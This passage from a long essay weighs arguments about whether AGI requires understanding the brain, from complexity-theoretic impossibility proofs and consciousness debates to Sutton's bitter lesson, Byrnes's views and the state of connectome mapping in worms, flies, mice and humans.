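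Their answer rebuts anyone who infers from Deutsch's principle that AGI is achievable in practice. It also makes their own claim narrower than "mathematically impossible" suggests, because the obstacle they describe is to copying a brain particle by particle. Less detailed emulation would need less information, and a system could replace the brain's functions without copying a brain at all.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not help, because it would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. But a person can't predict an open environment either. If a simulation responded to events as that person would, it would do everything that the person's thinking does.

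Near the end of the paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which they call intelligence. Brains are finite physical objects and do this without a complete mathematical model of their surroundings, so a system can cope with a non-ergodic world without one. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that brains cope by some means that no computer could share, but their argument then depends on what those means are. They can't be inferred from ergodicity, and neuroscientists have not yet identified them.

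### The claimed proof that learning is intractable

The most precise argument against AGI assumes that thinking is computation. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, make it with colleagues in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that some algorithm generates human behaviour and that a computer could therefore reproduce it in principle. But they claim to prove that machine learning cannot find such an algorithm in a realistic amount of time, so they call it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind.

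They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with the things people might do in them. Her data contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. They call her task AI-by-Learning. She must find a program no longer than *K*, the space she has available, that runs an algorithm *A* satisfying

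Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation drawn from *D*, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation. The formula requires *A* to choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and *A* has to beat 1% by the margin ε(*n*). This margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to produce such a program every time, and the probability that it does may shrink in the same way.

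A problem is intractable if no method can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For an input of size 100, for example, a method that takes *n*² steps, which is polynomial, needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps, which is not, needs about 10³⁰. The proof shows that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for a huge family of problems that researchers have failed to solve quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

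To show this, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of *n* binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

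Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, so that guessing would succeed half the time. She would run her method several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one. If it clearly beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if it did not, she could conclude with high confidence that there was none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so she cannot have such a method.

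Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that existing AI systems are "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look, and that anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They apply the result to separate capacities such as language and reasoning as well as to the whole mind. They also argue that engineers could not build the capacities one at a time and join them together, because that would itself be a fast method for building the whole.

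### What the proof covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts the mathematics for the general problem but denies that it applies to people. He points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows *D* to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Dr Ingenia's method might therefore learn human behaviour very well but be useless on the strings of Perfect-vs-Chance. She could not then use it to solve that problem, and the contradiction would disappear.

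The remaining proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable. Computer scientists have known this in broad terms since the 1980s. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gives the example of labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner can find no pattern to use. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is this hard to learn, and it has a great deal of structure. For instance, a human chess player's moves nearly always follow the rules.

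He shows the problem by substituting a different task in the proof. The mathematics contains nothing specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, and prove in the same way that learning to label them is intractable. But neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial. A proof that a general problem is hard does not show that every instance of it is hard.

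The argument fails even though it assumes ideal conditions for Dr Ingenia. Van Rooij and colleagues say these conditions make the difficulty of her task a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one. Clean data and a low standard of success do make her task easier, but having to learn any distribution at all makes it harder, perhaps much harder, so its difficulty is not a lower bound.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour includes patterns as hard to learn as any. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the training data include what they write down, the task may become easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, no learner could succeed, but we would learn nothing interesting about human thought from that failure.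 He also notes that a learning method has built-in tendencies that suit some patterns better than others, as those of convolutional networks suit images. A proof about human behaviour would have to show that no method has tendencies suited to that behaviour.

Children are a reason to doubt that such a proof is possible, because they learn to speak and act like the people around them from a limited number of examples. They can do this partly because evolution has given them a brain suited to the task, a kind of advantage that the proof does not account for. This does not show that engineers will find an equivalent, and Guerzhoy does not claim that they will, only that neither side has a proof.

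His objection seems decisive against the claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable. *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, 2026) restates the theorem without answering the objection. It says that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The preprint says that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way, while the published version says "cannot realistically approximate" and limits the claim to cognition across all domains. The published claim is more cautious, but the article still does not show that a result about arbitrary distributions applies to human ones.

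Even if the proof were repaired, it would not rule out functional replacement. AI-by-Learning is the problem of producing a program that does what people would do. An AGI has to do cognitive work at least as well as a capable person, which it can do without behaving like one. Chess programs, for example, play moves that no human would consider. For tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as games and formal proofs, engineers can train a system by rewarding success, without samples of human behaviour. A proof that copying people is intractable would not cover such training, though it would still matter for tasks where the only standard of success is what people do.

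Van Rooij and Guest are more persuasive about explanation. People used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them by the pull of the moon, and the tables themselves don't explain the tides. An AI system may likewise predict what people do without explaining how they think. This is a good argument against treating an LLM as a theory of the mind, and it counts against assuming that such a system is a mechanistic replacement. But prediction alone can be enough for practical purposes, such as deciding when to leave harbour.

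Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if producing creatures with human language is intractable for any physical process, it is very strange that the Earth produced some. In his view, either the usual assumption about hard problems is wrong, or an exponentially unlikely event took place here. This seems too quick to me. Intractability describes how the required computation grows as a problem gets larger, so it does not rule out solving one instance of a fixed size, especially over billions of years. Evolution also did not have to match a set of examples. Still, human beings show that at least one physical process can produce general intelligence, and anyone who argues that engineers could not do so with another process has to explain why.

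### Consciousness and living bodies

Many people who deny that a computer could think mean that it could not be conscious, in the sense that there would be nothing it was like to be that computer. Alexander Lerchner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, defends a version of this view in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that computation is a description that depends on someone who sorts physical states into symbols, not something physical objects do by themselves.

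A simple circuit illustrates the idea. Its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If engineers read a high voltage as 1, the circuit computes AND, because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If they read a low voltage as 1, the same circuit computes OR, because it gives 1 when either input is 1. The circuit's physical properties do not determine which of the two it computes. Lerchner concludes that running the right program cannot be what makes a system conscious, because which program it is running depends on an observer who is already conscious. In his view, a computer can simulate a conscious being without being conscious. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but because of what it is physically made of, not because of its program.

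People who think the right computation is enough for consciousness can reply that the pattern of causes inside a machine is the same whatever anyone calls its voltages, and that this pattern is what matters. But even if Lerchner is right, his argument concerns what the machine experiences and does not change what it can do. The circuit's output voltage is still high in exactly the same conditions, and a machine built from such circuits still prints the same proof or moves the same robot arm.

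In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth says he thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. Brains keep the body alive by constantly predicting and regulating its state, including its heartbeat and chemistry, and he suggests that emotion and the sense of self grow out of this. One also can't cleanly separate what a living brain does from what it is made of, the way one can separate software from hardware. Seth holds that intelligence and consciousness are different but happen to go together in humans, so on his account a machine could become highly intelligent without becoming conscious.

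The philosopher John Searle observed in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched. A simulation of a brain may likewise lack consciousness. But a simulated calculator gives real answers, and a valid proof written by a simulated mathematician would be a real proof. As with the proof, the value of much of the work people do by thinking lies in the result.

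Anyone who argues that machines lack an ability because they lack experience would need to name a task that requires experience. They would also need to show that machines keep failing at it and give some reason to think that the missing experience is the cause. In some roles, experience is also part of what people want. Someone in mourning may want to talk to a person who has felt grief, and a machine that said the same words would not be a replacement. This limits how far machines would replace people, for reasons unrelated to how well the machines reason.

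Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argues that no ordinary computer could match the abilities of human mathematicians. He draws on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose thinks human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and concludes that their thinking cannot consist of following rules of that kind. Critics usually reply that mathematicians can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody has shown that they know this about whatever rules their own brains follow. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so any rules they follow may not be consistent.

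Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers can't reproduce human cognition because of the body's role in it. They say that practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness, guides most human behaviour and supports the rest of our thinking, and that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. People can't write down how they keep their balance or sense that a conversation is going badly, but cameras and sensors can record what they do, and a robot can produce its own data by trying things and failing. We don't know whether such data would be enough, and building and testing robots is a better way to find out than arguing from the fact that the skill is unconscious.

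## The view that AGI does not require understanding the brain

People who think engineers can build AGI without understanding the brain usually give four reasons. Engineers built aircraft without reproducing birds. Evolution produced brains without understanding anything. Learning systems acquire abilities that their designers never specified. And general AI methods that use more computation have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human knowledge. These reasons concern functional replacement, since none would help anyone copy the brain's processes.

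### The aeroplane analogy

In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interviews, Jianhua Cang, a neuroscientist at the University of Virginia, compares AI and the brain to aeroplanes and birds. An airliner can carry hundreds of people across an ocean without feathers or flapping wings. Cang says that birds and aeroplanes serve different purposes under different constraints, so a solution that works in AI need not be the one evolution found.

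Aircraft builders did need to understand something about flight. The lift on a wing is

lift = ½ρ*v*²*SC*

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* is the speed, *S* is the area of the wing and *C* is a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Doubling the speed, for example, quadruples the lift. When the Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced less lift than published figures had led them to expect, they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of small model wings. They also had a clear test of success, which was whether a machine could take off under its own power with a person aboard, stay up under control and land safely. They did learn from birds too. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and the brothers controlled their aircraft's roll by twisting its wings.

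For general intelligence, the nearest thing to lift is probably prediction error. In 2020, researchers found that an LLM's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as engineers use more computation to train it. Roughly,

error ∝ (computation)^(−*a*)

If *a* is 0.05, ten times the computation reduces the error by about 11%, and a hundred times reduces it by about 21%. Engineers can test small models to estimate how well a large one will do before paying for it, much as the Wrights tested small wings. But these curves depend on the design of the network. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, points out in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the 2020 study found different curves for transformers and for an older kind of network. Nobody has an equation that covers both brains and LLMs in the way the lift equation covers both birds and aeroplanes. Nobody has an equation for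 how low the prediction error must be before a system can run a company or devise a scientific theory, either.

A clear test of success for AGI is even harder to find. One flight proved that a machine could fly, but no single performance can prove that a system can do the full range of human cognitive work. A computer can immediately check a game of chess or a formal proof, but judging a choice of research programme may take years, and experts may still disagree.

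Aeroplanes also never took over everything that birds do. They cannot land on a twig, find their own food or heal a damaged wing, but this did not matter because their builders wanted only transport. The builders of AGI cannot choose to reproduce only the convenient abilities. The analogy is good evidence that machines can match or beat a natural ability by other means once engineers know what to measure, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for every cognitive ability at once.

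### Evolution and training

Evolution shows that a process with no understanding can produce general intelligence. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to work with, so its success doesn't show that such a process is practical for engineers. Engineers do have some advantages over evolution, since they can choose what to select for, keep a design that would have died in the wild, and change many parts at once.

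In a small 1996 experiment, Adrian Thompson produced a working circuit that nobody had designed or fully understood. He used an evolutionary program to vary and select the configuration of a reprogrammable chip until it could tell two tones apart. Byrnes describes the result in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, an essay written by September 2020. The circuit had only 37 logic gates, which hardly seemed enough. Some of its transistors did not act as on/off switches, and some parts seemed to influence others through electromagnetic effects or the power supply. The drawback was that the circuit behaved differently on other chips of the same model.

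Training a neural network similarly lets engineers build an ability without understanding it. They choose the network's design, the data, a measure of success and a rule for changing the weights, but they do not write down the ability itself. A program that learns Go by playing against itself learns which positions are promising, including some that its programmers could not have judged. This undermines the claim that people can build only what they can explain, at least for abilities that training has already produced, but it leaves open whether training can produce the rest.

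### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have been general ones that use ever more computation. He says researchers keep building in their own knowledge because it helps during a typical project. If the computation that a pound buys doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold during a three-year project, so built-in knowledge matters. Over twenty years it grows about a thousandfold, and a simple method that can use all of it overtakes methods that rely on built-in knowledge.

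His first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs containing knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once programmed their systems to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but later dropped these features in favour of networks that learn what to look for.

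Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that engineers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover those contents. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

Sutton argues against building in knowledge of the subject and of "how we think we think", which usually came from introspection or expertise rather than from neuroscience. If someone discovered the cortex's learning rule, it would be a meta-method, and his essay gives no reason to avoid using it. Sutton says that he wants AI agents that "can discover like we can". He also notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution. That idea came partly from brain research.

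In all his examples, success could also be measured. A chess program wins or loses, and an engineer can compare a speech recogniser's output with a transcript. More computation helps a program find better answers only if there is a way to tell better answers from worse ones, so the lesson is least secure for work that people find hard to judge. The lesson also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. Still, the researchers whose methods were overtaken had good reasons to think their knowledge was essential, and they were wrong in all four fields. That should make people cautious about calling any particular knowledge about the mind indispensable.

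### Byrnes's intermediate position

Byrnes thinks that present machines lack something important that the brain has, but that engineers could supply it without understanding most of the brain. He concedes to neuroscientists that brains probably do some useful things in ways that nobody will be able to explain in practice. His main example is a group of thirty-odd neurons that controls rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have its wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but they still cannot fully explain how it works. He takes the example from Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain* and says that he has not checked the studies behind it.

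Byrnes proposes that whenever a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why it helps, then write a program that does the same. A circuit that produces a rhythm may be complicated, for example, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. He reasons that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so those regularities should explain why a circuit's function is useful. Cochlear implants illustrate this approach. They turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve without copying the fluid and membranes of the inner ear. The result differs from normal hearing, but many users can follow speech.

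He then applies this to the neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's outer layer. In his view, it is a fairly uniform learning machine that builds a model of the world and uses it to choose actions that bring reward. An adult's neocortex also contains what it has learned, such as a language, thousands of faces and the way to the station. Engineers need only the learning algorithm, because a machine running it could learn the rest from its own experience. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, Byrnes loosely compares the knowledge they need to knowing how to train a convolutional network. Many people can train one without being able to say what its individual weights do.

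The size of the genome supports part of this view. The genome has about three billion letters, each carrying up to two bits, so it can hold about six billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, or roughly 17,000 for each of those bits. Genes therefore cannot specify the strength of each connection and must instead encode rules for growth and learning. Byrnes infers that the brain's design must be fairly simple. But a simple design can still be hard to find, just as a 20-character password is short but hard to guess.

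The step from "useful" to "possible to explain" is less secure. Byrnes is much less confident of it for the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks contain evolved instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others, in which case there would be no simple account of what it is for. The neocortex would raise the same difficulty if evolution had tuned its areas separately. His stomach example is also an easy one, because everyone could see that the circuit produced a rhythm, whereas imagination still has no such clear description. Byrnes can answer that a good enough learning algorithm would acquire imagination without anyone describing it, but his case then depends heavily on there being one main algorithm.

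Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain as some evidence for the division between a simple learner and complicated instincts. The study found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits Byrnes's picture, though the number of cell types in a region is an indirect measure of how complicated its algorithm is.

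#### Objections and later work

Byrnes wrote that the main principles of human intelligence would be easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. A reader objected that he was comparing an outline of the algorithm in humans with a molecular account of the worm. Byrnes agreed that, on equal terms, the human nervous system is obviously harder to understand. His remaining claim, which is more modest and more plausible, is that explaining how a brain produces a few specific abilities, such as conversation and invention, is easier than explaining everything it does that helps the animal survive and reproduce.

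Another reader suggested that psychologists could find the algorithms through behavioural experiments, with little need for neuroscience. Byrnes replied that he had seen no convincing case of anyone doing this while ignoring how the brain is built. He thinks experiments on adults mostly reveal what people have learned and experiments on infants mostly reveal what is innate, while AGI builders need to know the learning algorithm that connects the two. He therefore still sees a limited role for neuroscience.

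A third objection was that practical AGI would need more brain-like chips because ordinary ones use too much energy. Byrnes estimated that a computer could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much per hour as his local minimum wage. The brain uses 20 watts, so the computer would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $14 an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

In his later writing, he is less confident that researchers understand the algorithm itself. His early essay described a "gut feeling" that they already vaguely understood how the neocortex produces intelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that "Nobody knows how it works", that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and that the simulations based on them are toy models with no practical use. He also predicts that LLMs will never become AGI, however much engineers improve them, but that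 a different kind of system probably will within 5 to 25 years.

One objection is that someone would already have found a much better algorithm if one existed, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes answers that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. People were slow to put wheels on suitcases, and mathematicians have yet to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that such an algorithm could remain undiscovered, but they are no evidence that it exists. He relies on the human cortex as evidence that it does. The cortex shows that some physical system can learn to do everything people do, but not that its method is simple or that no other method would work. Byrnes says he will not argue for his claim about LLMs in that piece.

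Byrnes therefore accepts part of premise (2), because he thinks AGI needs a mechanism that present machines lack. But he doesn't think neuroscientists must understand the brain before anyone can find that mechanism. In *Two subsystems*, part of his series on brain-like AGI, he argues that researchers could plausibly work out enough of both the learning and the instinctive parts of the brain within a decade or two, though it could take longer. If he is right, AGI could arrive fairly soon even if the brain remains poorly understood.

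### What AI took from neuroscience

AI's progress would be poor evidence that engineers can do without brain science if its main ideas had come from the brain. The oldest and most important idea borrowed from biology is the artificial neuron, which McCulloch and Pitts based on what physiologists knew in 1943. Every modern neural network uses a descendant of it. Learning through changes in connection strength also has roots in biology. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey that grew out of a University of Georgia course, credit Donald Hebb with the first mechanistic account of it. Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the first becomes more effective at doing so. Engineers could use these ideas without knowing how the brain imagines or reasons.

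David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to a similar edge anywhere within a wider area. Engineers borrowed this arrangement for convolutional networks but changed the mechanism. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across a whole image and then combines the results, whereas the brain cannot reuse one set of synapses across the visual field. Connecting every pixel of a 100 × 100 image to 10,000 units would take 100 million weights, but a single 5 × 5 filter needs only 25.

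In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interviews, Timothy Dunn of Duke University describes a study in which a trained network's responses to images closely resembled those of biological neurons. If the network's design came partly from the cortex, this resemblance is not independent evidence that engineering leads to brain-like solutions. But Dunn adds that different designs can produce similar responses, which suggests that the task accounts for some of the resemblance.

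With dopamine, ideas also travelled from AI to neuroscience. Sutton and others developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' work on how animals learn to expect rewards. The method uses the error

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

where *r* is the reward just received, *V* is the future reward that the program expects from a situation, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a program expects 5 points from its current position. It makes a move, gains 1 point and now expects another 6. With γ = 1, the error is 1 + 6 − 5 = 2, so the program raises its estimate of the earlier position. Neuroscientists later found that some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely parallels this error. The brain data strengthened researchers' confidence in a method that computer scientists already had.

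The history of experience replay is also mixed. In 2013, DeepMind presented a system that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. It stored moments of play and trained on random samples of them, which Asterisk compares to the way the hippocampus rehearses past experience. DeepMind's chief executive gave early talks with titles such as "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". But Long-Ji Lin had already described experience replay in 1992, and the method has an engineering justification, since consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical and a random sample teaches the network more than the latest few. The comparison with the hippocampus may have encouraged DeepMind to use the method, but engineers could have arrived at it without that.

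AI developers who borrow from neuroscience can also copy outdated ideas about the brain. Nachum Ulanovsky of the Weizmann Institute of Science recalls talking to the chief technology officer of an AI company that was modelling navigation. The company had made assumptions about place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Ulanovsky's recordings showed that real place cells could respond in several places and at several scales, and the company realised that its assumptions were wrong.

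The transformer owes much less to brain science. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. Its central operation, called attention, updates the representation of each token by taking a weighted average of information from other tokens:

new information = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here each *v* is information from one token, and the weights *a* add up to 1. In "The cup fell off the table and it broke", the network might give "cup" a weight of 0.7 when updating "it", and spread the remaining 0.3 over the other words. The network computes new weights for each sentence. The design was attractive partly because computers could process all the words of a training sentence at the same time.

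Shankar and colleagues say that attention mirrors processes in the brain, whereas Asterisk says that the transformer owes little to the brain. Both could be right, because two things can work alike without one having inspired the other. The shared name "attention" is weak evidence either way. Transformers still consist largely of weighted connections adjusted by training, ideas that date from 1943 and 1958. But the step that separated them from earlier networks came mainly from work on translation and from the demands of computer hardware. The transformer, the most successful design in modern AI, therefore supports the view that engineers can make large advances without new discoveries about the brain.

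### Whether the remaining abilities will come the same way

NeuroAI researchers can accept this history and still doubt that it will continue. Zador and colleagues, for example, think that matching how animals interact with the physical world will take new ideas from neuroscience. Engineers tend to solve the problems that suit their methods first, and in AI these have been problems with plenty of data or a quick way to score an answer. Their early successes are therefore not a fair sample of all the problems, and the speed of those successes is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

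According to Asterisk, brain research might help show what signals should drive learning in AI. Researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules, it says, but have explored these signals too little. Young songbirds, for example, memorise an adult's song and practise it thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. If Marblestone's hunch is right and the human brain also learns from many such signals, knowing what they are might help engineers train machines more effectively.

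This is a fair warning against assuming that more computation will be enough, but it is not evidence that computation will fail. Zador's mistaken prediction about language models shows how easily an expert can misjudge which abilities require knowledge of the brain to build. The songbird's signals are only a candidate for the missing ingredient, since a machine might learn the same skills from different signals. Engineers might also find the ingredient by trial and error and learn only afterwards that brains use it too, much as happened with dopamine.

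## What is known about the brain's wiring, and how much of it a machine would need

Engineers would need to know how the brain's cells connect to build a replacement that copies its mechanisms. A connectome is a map of the nerve cells in a brain, or part of one, and the synapses between them. Neuroscientists have mapped the whole brain of an adult worm and an adult fly, but only small pieces of mammal brains.

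### The maps so far

To make a connectome, researchers harden brain tissue, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and follow every cell from one image to the next. The first nearly complete map, of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, appeared in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, but the map took about 10,000 images, according to *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* (2019).

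The next map of an adult brain came almost 40 years later, when Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped the brain of one female fruit fly in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. Software traced the cells, and scientists and volunteers spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. When the team proofread 826 of the neurons again, little changed. The software also found about 130 million synapses, but fewer than half of them link two identified neurons in the map, because many of the finest branches have not been traced back to a cell. Even so, the map is unlikely to miss a connection between two neurons entirely, since connected neurons usually share several synapses.

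Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues came fairly close in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025). They recorded the activity of about 75,900 neurons while a mouse watched video clips, then cut the same piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices. People supervised the cutting in shifts around the clock for 12 days, and the imaging took six months.

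Proofreading is much slower. By September 2024, the team had proofread the axons of only 1,433 neurons, some more fully than others. An axon can need 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. At 500 a week, one person would need roughly 300 to 3,000 years to correct the axons of all 84,000 neurons the team has separated from their neighbours. Better software is already reducing this work.

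The human tissue came from a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a damaged area beneath it. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps about a cubic millimetre of it. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports that only about 16,000 of the sample's 57,000 cells are neurons. Most of the others are glia, which support the neurons. The software missed about 11% of the synapses that excite other cells and 35% of those that inhibit them. The sample was only 0.17 millimetres thick, so many fibres leave it before reaching the cells they connect to.

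| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole worm | 302 | about 10,000 |
| Whole adult fly brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million between identified neurons |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | at least 84,000 | 524 million detected |
| Cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex | about 16,000 | about 150 million detected |
| Whole human brain (unmapped) | about 86 billion | about 100 trillion |

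Researchers are still working out what the fly map contains. In June 2026, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues used a reconstruction of a full adult fly brain to trace how touch-sensitive bristles on the head connect to the circuits that aim the fly's grooming movements (*A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*).

A human brain has over five million times as many neurons as the human fragment. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* cites an estimate that images of a whole human brain would fill about two million petabytes. The human fragment supports this estimate. Its images filled 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre, so images of a whole brain, with a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would fill 1.7 million petabytes. The paper also cites an estimate that mapping all the brain's synapses with the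 methods of the time would take about ten million years, which is a poor forecast because it assumes that the methods never improve.

The finished map of a human brain would be far smaller than the images. If each of its 100 trillion connections took ten bytes to record, the whole list would fill one petabyte, which an ordinary data centre can hold.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome would not be enough to run a copy of a brain. Electron microscope images show where synapses are but do not directly show how strongly one neuron affects another, so researchers usually estimate that strength by counting the synapses between the two. They also have to infer whether a neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. Dorkenwald and colleagues used software to predict which transmitter each fly neuron releases and assumed that each releases only one, although some release more.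 Their images were not sharp enough to reveal electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from cell to cell.

The map also doesn't show what each neuron does with its inputs. Quanta Magazine describes a neuron in the maggot that has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. It signals how far the body has stretched by firing faster the further the body stretches, which no one could learn by counting its connections.

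Other signals do not travel along the wiring. They include neuropeptides, which are small proteins that can act on distant cells, and neuromodulators. In flies, hunger changes how the neurons that sense sugar respond, so a hungry fly and a well-fed one with identical wiring may respond differently to the same drop of syrup. A simulation that does not represent hunger could not reproduce both responses.

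Each map also records one animal at one moment, although synapses change as animals learn. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares one fly's brain with a large part of another's. Strong connections were largely the same in both, but the number of synapses in a connection varied surprisingly, even between the two sides of one brain. In a region needed for learning and memory, one fly had almost twice as many cells of one type as the other. These differences may not matter for understanding how flies work in general, but they do matter for brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves as that brain would.

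Researchers have had a nearly complete map of the worm's wiring for 40 years and still cannot fully explain its behaviour. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites recent studies that measured how activity spreads through the worm's nervous system. The anatomical connections alone predicted the spread poorly, apparently because chemical signals outside the synapses carry part of it.

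The worm's 302 neurons are still hard to understand, partly because the wiring map omits signals that researchers can measure. Adding those measurements may improve predictions a great deal. People sometimes cite the worm as proof that the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, can't be understood, but it is better evidence that a wiring diagram alone won't explain a brain.

### What researchers have predicted from wiring

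Shiu and colleagues tested how far wiring alone could go in the fly. They simulated 127,400 neurons, using the connectome for the connections and the predicted transmitters to decide which neurons excite and which inhibit. Every neuron followed the same simple rule:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*₀)) / *T*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds and *g* is the combined signal from other neurons. When a connected neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse and falls by the same amount for each inhibitory one, and the change then fades within a few milliseconds. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. By these equations, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once. A hundred would raise its voltage by about 4 millivolts, short of the 7 it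 needs to fire.

The 0.275 was the only number in the model that Shiu and colleagues could adjust, and they did not train the model. When they switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it feeds through. This result depended on the details of the map. The real wiring activated a key motor neuron in every simulation, but wiring with randomly shuffled connection strengths did so in only 1 of 100.

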